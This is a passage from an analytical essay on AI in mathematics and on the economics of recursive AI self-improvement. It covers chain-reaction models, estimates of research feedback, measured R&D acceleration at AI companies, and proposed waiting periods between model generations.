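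Alpöge thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry functions from one setting of number theory to another. For a sum over numbers up to X, the chain has √X links, so a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge writes that this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that there were tens of such moments.

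It is hard to say how much of the success belongs to Alpöge and how much to Claude. Alpöge, a strong number theorist, chose the problem and the direction, which are two of the factors in Shockley's account of research. Claude supplied steps he had not foreseen and, by his account, "far outpaced" him near the end. Most of the October results needed no expert guide, but someone had already chosen the problems.

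The proof's length is a poor guide to the insight behind it. It has 17 million lines of Lean, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* called it unreadable to humans. Alpöge says the argument contains far more mathematics than he had imagined it would, but he expects people to simplify it massively. If they can reduce it to a few short ideas, human mathematicians lacked insight more than stamina or breadth, and the comparison with Einstein will look stronger.

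## AI systems doing AI research

Unlike a system that proves theorems, an AI system that does AI research may produce a successor that is better at the same work. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed even the cleverest people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Toby Ord quotes this passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of the mathematics of recursive self-improvement.

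The central question of Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is how large each improvement would be, which Good did not ask. Yudkowsky called this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains when it uses its thinking to build a better mind. The answer depends partly on how much research ability rises with intelligence, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last.

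### When one improvement leads to another

Yudkowsky has often compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. Suppose that each improvement to an AI system makes k further improvements possible on average. One improvement by human researchers then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

improvements, as long as k is below 1. The total is 2 at k = 0.5, 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. From k = 1 upward, it has no limit.

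A small change in k therefore has a large effect on the total only when k is near 1. Adding 0.009 to k raises the total by less than 2% when k is 0.5, but multiplies it by ten when k is 0.99.

The argument about Einstein depends on a sharp threshold like this, but this one isn't tied to Einstein's level. The value of k depends on how hard the remaining improvements are to find, how many copies of a system a laboratory can run, and how much computing power it has for experiments. A million copies of a competent researcher might raise k above 1, while a single system with Einstein's ability but no computers for experiments would leave it near zero. k can also fall below 1 again as researchers use up the easier improvements.

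Passing the threshold would be hard to notice at first, because the first ten terms of the sum add up to 9.6 at k = 0.99 and 10.5 at k = 1.01. It would take a much longer run to see that one reaction is dying out while the other is growing.

### A model of the feedback loop

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a more detailed model for Forethought. In their scenario, an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Its supply of computing power stays fixed, so only its software, including algorithms, data and training methods, can improve. Software counts as doubled when the company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same computers, or makes an equally useful improvement.

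The key number in the model is r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. At r = 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much work as the last, but the company also has twice as many AI researchers to do it, so the pace stays the same. At r = 1.2, the next doubling takes only 1.78 times as much work, so twice as many researchers finish it in 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much work and 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

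This simple version assumes that twice as many researchers work twice as fast. Davidson and Houlden allow for duplicated effort and limited computing power by multiplying the exponent by a factor p, and their median assumptions imply that p is about 0.3. Each doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the last at r = 1.2, and 1.09 times as long at r = 0.7. If r stays at 1.2 for 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement, progress speeds up tenfold in the simple version but only twofold with p at 0.3.

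Davidson and Houlden start their estimate of r from Epoch AI's research on image-recognition systems, which measured how quickly the cost of training them fell as the number of researchers grew. They then adjust it step by step:

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Falling cost of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after the main training | 4 |
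| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The largest available computers stop growing | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Returns to intelligence enter the model in the second row. A more efficient training method lets a company train a better AI on the same computers, and the model expresses the better AI's value as a number of copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that halving the compute needed for training is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2. If the other steps stay the same, 1.7 gives a final r of 1.0 and 2.5 gives 1.5. Whether progress speeds up can therefore depend on the value of better researchers relative to more researchers.

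Davidson and Houlden's full range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and they think progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating at first. They also assume that r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to those limits, and progress begins to slow. They estimate that self-improvement has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

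Computing power may hold progress back more than the model allows. An idea for a better training method is of little use until someone tests it, and a huge number of AI researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting. In the model, doubling the labour always brings the same percentage gain, however few chips each researcher has. If research needs labour and computing power in fairly fixed proportions, extra labour eventually adds nothing and r falls below 1. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that such an explosion would improve algorithms more than about tenfold.

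The evidence is mixed on whether labour can substitute for computing power in AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied data from four AI companies and found that labour was a good substitute in one version of their analysis, but hardly a substitute at all in another that accounted for the growing size of the most important experiments.

AI researchers interviewed by the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a more optimistic answer. They thought they would work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. At that rate, ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips would get up to six times as much done. But labour grows 900-fold in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, which would leave each researcher with far less computing power than the interviewees were asked to consider.

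### How long each round takes

If r stays above 1, the equations predict that software will become infinitely good on a particular date. Nobody expects that, and Ord traces the prediction to the assumption that AI improves continuously. In reality, a company designs a system, trains it, tests it and puts it to work on the next one. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit before any given date, so ability stays finite however large each gain is.

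Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described in 1985 how growth could in theory become infinite in a finite time. Suppose that computers double in speed after two years, and that the faster computers do the research for the next doubling in half the time. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. This works only because the length of each round, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. Ord considers this highly unlikely in practice. He concludes that growth could well be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time.

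Such growth could still overwhelm people. If each round took a month and doubled the ability of AI systems, their ability would grow 4,096-fold in a year. If each round added 10% instead, it would roughly triple.

The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows how much the speed of growth depends on the time between generations. Its k, the ratio of each generation of neutrons to the one before, was about 1.0006, and its power took about two minutes to double. Fewer than one in a hundred of a reactor's neutrons appear seconds after an atom splits, and the rest appear almost immediately. The late neutrons lengthen the average generation enough for people to control the reaction. With the same k and no late neutrons, the power would have doubled about once a second.

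Ord also notes that many recent models of self-improvement measure efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour more than an intelligence explosion. Because a company could also use its AI researchers to make the next ones more intelligent, Ord treats these models as something like a lower bound.

### Better researchers or more of them

Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while having researchers who think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Adding researchers helps less because they get in one another's way and duplicate work.

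Making AI researchers more intelligent may speed up research more than adding more of them. Some forecasters assume that a system trained with ten times the effective compute makes research progress four times as fast, which implies that doubling the effective compute makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, a company would need about a hundred times as many researchers to get the same fourfold gain from numbers alone.

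These returns are large but steady. According to the two earlier estimates, ten times the compute adds between a little over one SD and about 50 IQ points. The 2.4-point lead that a bell curve gives the most intelligent person in a billion would then speed up research by 7% to 20%. That gain is valuable for a company, but far smaller than the tenfold gain that people infer from Einstein's career.

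Research taste could make the returns to intelligence steeper. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments, and one researcher's ideas work one time in 100 while another's work one time in ten. The second researcher makes ten times as many discoveries with the same chips. Better taste therefore eases the shortage of computing power that adding more researchers would worsen.

The AI Futures Project's estimates in *AI 2027* depend heavily on research taste. According to Davidson and Houlden, the forecasters expected a fivefold acceleration from an AI that matches the best human programmers but has less research taste, and a 417-fold acceleration, about 83 times as large, from one that matches the best human researchers in every respect. The forecasters therefore expected steep returns to improvements within the human range, though they had no such AI researcher to measure.

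Some critics argue that a better researcher can't be equated with some number of ordinary ones, because a superhuman researcher could do things that no number of human researchers could. A 1999 chess game shows how far quality can outweigh numbers. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move, and he won. The crowd played far better than its average member would have, largely because a few strong young players recommended and explained moves.

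In research, unlike in a vote, only one member of a group needs to have the right idea, because everyone else can then use it. Einstein's rivals would probably have reached each of his main results between about a year and several decades later. So within the human range, more researchers and more time can make up for a good deal of brilliance. The critics may still be right about minds far above that range, because adding more people doesn't help if no human would ever have the idea.

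### What AI companies have measured

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work by mid-August 2026. The company announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

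EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes further figures that OpenAI published in November. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they give agents, so the figures do not isolate improvement in the agents themselves.

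The success rate also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A company that needs both still has to wait for people to write much of that code.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic also regularly tests how much Claude can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the result depends on how much the original program can be improved, and that real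 training runs do not speed up nearly as much.

Other gains look smaller the closer the measure comes to actual progress in AI:

| Measure at Anthropic | Gain |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Output with Claude compared with no AI, as the median of 130 employees estimated it in March 2026 | About 4 times |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models on well-defined tasks, as METR estimated it in autumn 2026 | About 2 times |

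Anthropic says the figure for code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the true benefit in March was probably somewhat below the employees' estimate. The bottom figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best outside evidence so far. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively credit AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, AI assistance alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast as before.

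The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and is 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the conclusion. Naam called the redaction irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

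A survey at OpenAI suggests a similar overall gain. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If the remaining 60% could then do all the work, the agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. However, this estimate rests on a hypothetical choice that no team had to make.

Amdahl's law explains the gap between eight times the code and twice the progress. Under this rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. If writing code takes half of researchers' time and becomes eight times as fast while everything else stays the same, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic ran into this limit when its engineers began producing code faster than people could review it.

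Amdahl's law can also produce a sudden jump. If AI does a share s of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. This is the chain reaction formula with s in place of k. Raising the share from 50% to 51% increases the maximum speed by about 2%, but raising it from 98% to 99% doubles it. A small gain in ability could therefore bring a large gain in research output just before AI takes over the last human tasks. Those might be tasks that don't require genius, such as reviewing code or repairing a data centre.

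The last tasks may well include research taste. Anthropic tested Claude's taste on 129 moments from real work when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw only what had come before and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 had the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude was getting better at catching mistakes, but its judgment was still well below that of a good researcher making a good decision.

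Anthropic argues that this weakness may matter less than it seems, because great new ideas in AI are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In one experiment that supports this, agents running on Claude worked on how a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

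If Anthropic is right that most progress in AI research is routine, the field is a poor place to look for an advantage like Einstein's. Many copies of a competent, fast and patient AI system could greatly speed up the work without being more intelligent than the best human researchers.

### Ideas becoming harder to find

Each improvement also uses up an idea, which makes the next one harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, measured this effect. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the whole American economy, the paper found that research productivity halved about every 13 years. OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) uses the 18-fold figure to argue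 that science needs AI's help.

The philosopher David Thorstad relies partly on this evidence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that an intelligence explosion would require self-improvement to keep accelerating for a long time, even as ideas become harder to find and bottlenecks appear. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in areas such as chess. The chess figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Elo ratings are logarithmic.

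Bloom's evidence doesn't rule out an explosion either, because ideas can become harder to find while r stays above 1. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, which gives an r of about 5. If chips could have designed their successors without human help, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research, progress would have accelerated sharply. For the American economy as a whole, the same calculation gives an r of only about 0.3. The r for AI software could lie anywhere between these two values, and Davidson and Houlden expect AI software to become more like other fields as it matures.

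Human history also can't show what happens when researchers become more intelligent. The engineers who designed chips in 2014 had better tools than those of 1971 but were roughly as intelligent. An AI that became more intelligent as the problems became harder might keep up, but only if the benefit of each gain in intelligence outweighed the extra difficulty of finding the next one.

In his 2010 paper on the singularity, David Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this proportionality thesis, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designers could build one that is 10% more intelligent again, and so on. Thorstad and other critics see no good reason to believe the thesis. If the gains instead halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines would never be more than about 21%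 more intelligent than the first designers.

Chalmers's thesis is hard even to state, because nobody knows what 10% more intelligence means. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the same difficulty for models of self-improvement in general. The thesis can be tested only if it is restated without the word "intelligence", for example by asking whether systems that do twice as much AI research produce successors that again do twice as much.

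Naam (2026) makes the strongest recent case that the loop is too weak, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Naam estimated from the data available in September that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. That corresponds to a k between 0.1 and 0.2, so each unit of improvement by human researchers would lead to a total of only 1.1 to 1.25 units. Naam also argued that companies have to keep spending exponentially more to maintain the pace of progress, and that better AI may be necessary just to keep it from slowing down.

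Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration at the time, but METR has since reported a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The METR result counts against the idea that AI assistance has made little difference, but a doubling can be a one-off gain. If AI makes every researcher twice as productive and then brings no further gains, progress continues at the higher speed without accelerating. The pace would have to keep rising with each new generation of models to show that self-improvement is sustaining itself.

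### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In a second essay on November 30, he proposed a law requiring AI companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of later ones.

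A fixed wait gives people time to examine a new model before it can influence its successor. Towards Keeperhood had similarly advised developers to stop and audit a system that improves unusually fast. A fixed wait doesn't depend on anyone noticing something unusual, which would matter a great deal if a small, ordinary-looking improvement brought a large gain in research ability.

Amodei describes the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The comparison is slightly off because control rods lower k by absorbing neutrons. A waiting period leaves k about the same but lengthens the generation time, as the late neutrons did in Chicago, so it slows a chain reaction without stopping it.

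Waiting before using each new AI system may delay superintelligence only briefly. Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated such waits with the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A 60-day wait after each new system delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the best system already in use, which is only slightly weaker. If small gains in intelligence made a much larger difference to research, the older system would be far less useful than the new one, and each wait would hold back more progress.

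Critics want a much longer slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the most dangerous abilities, in which case waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an international agreement.

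Anthropic is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
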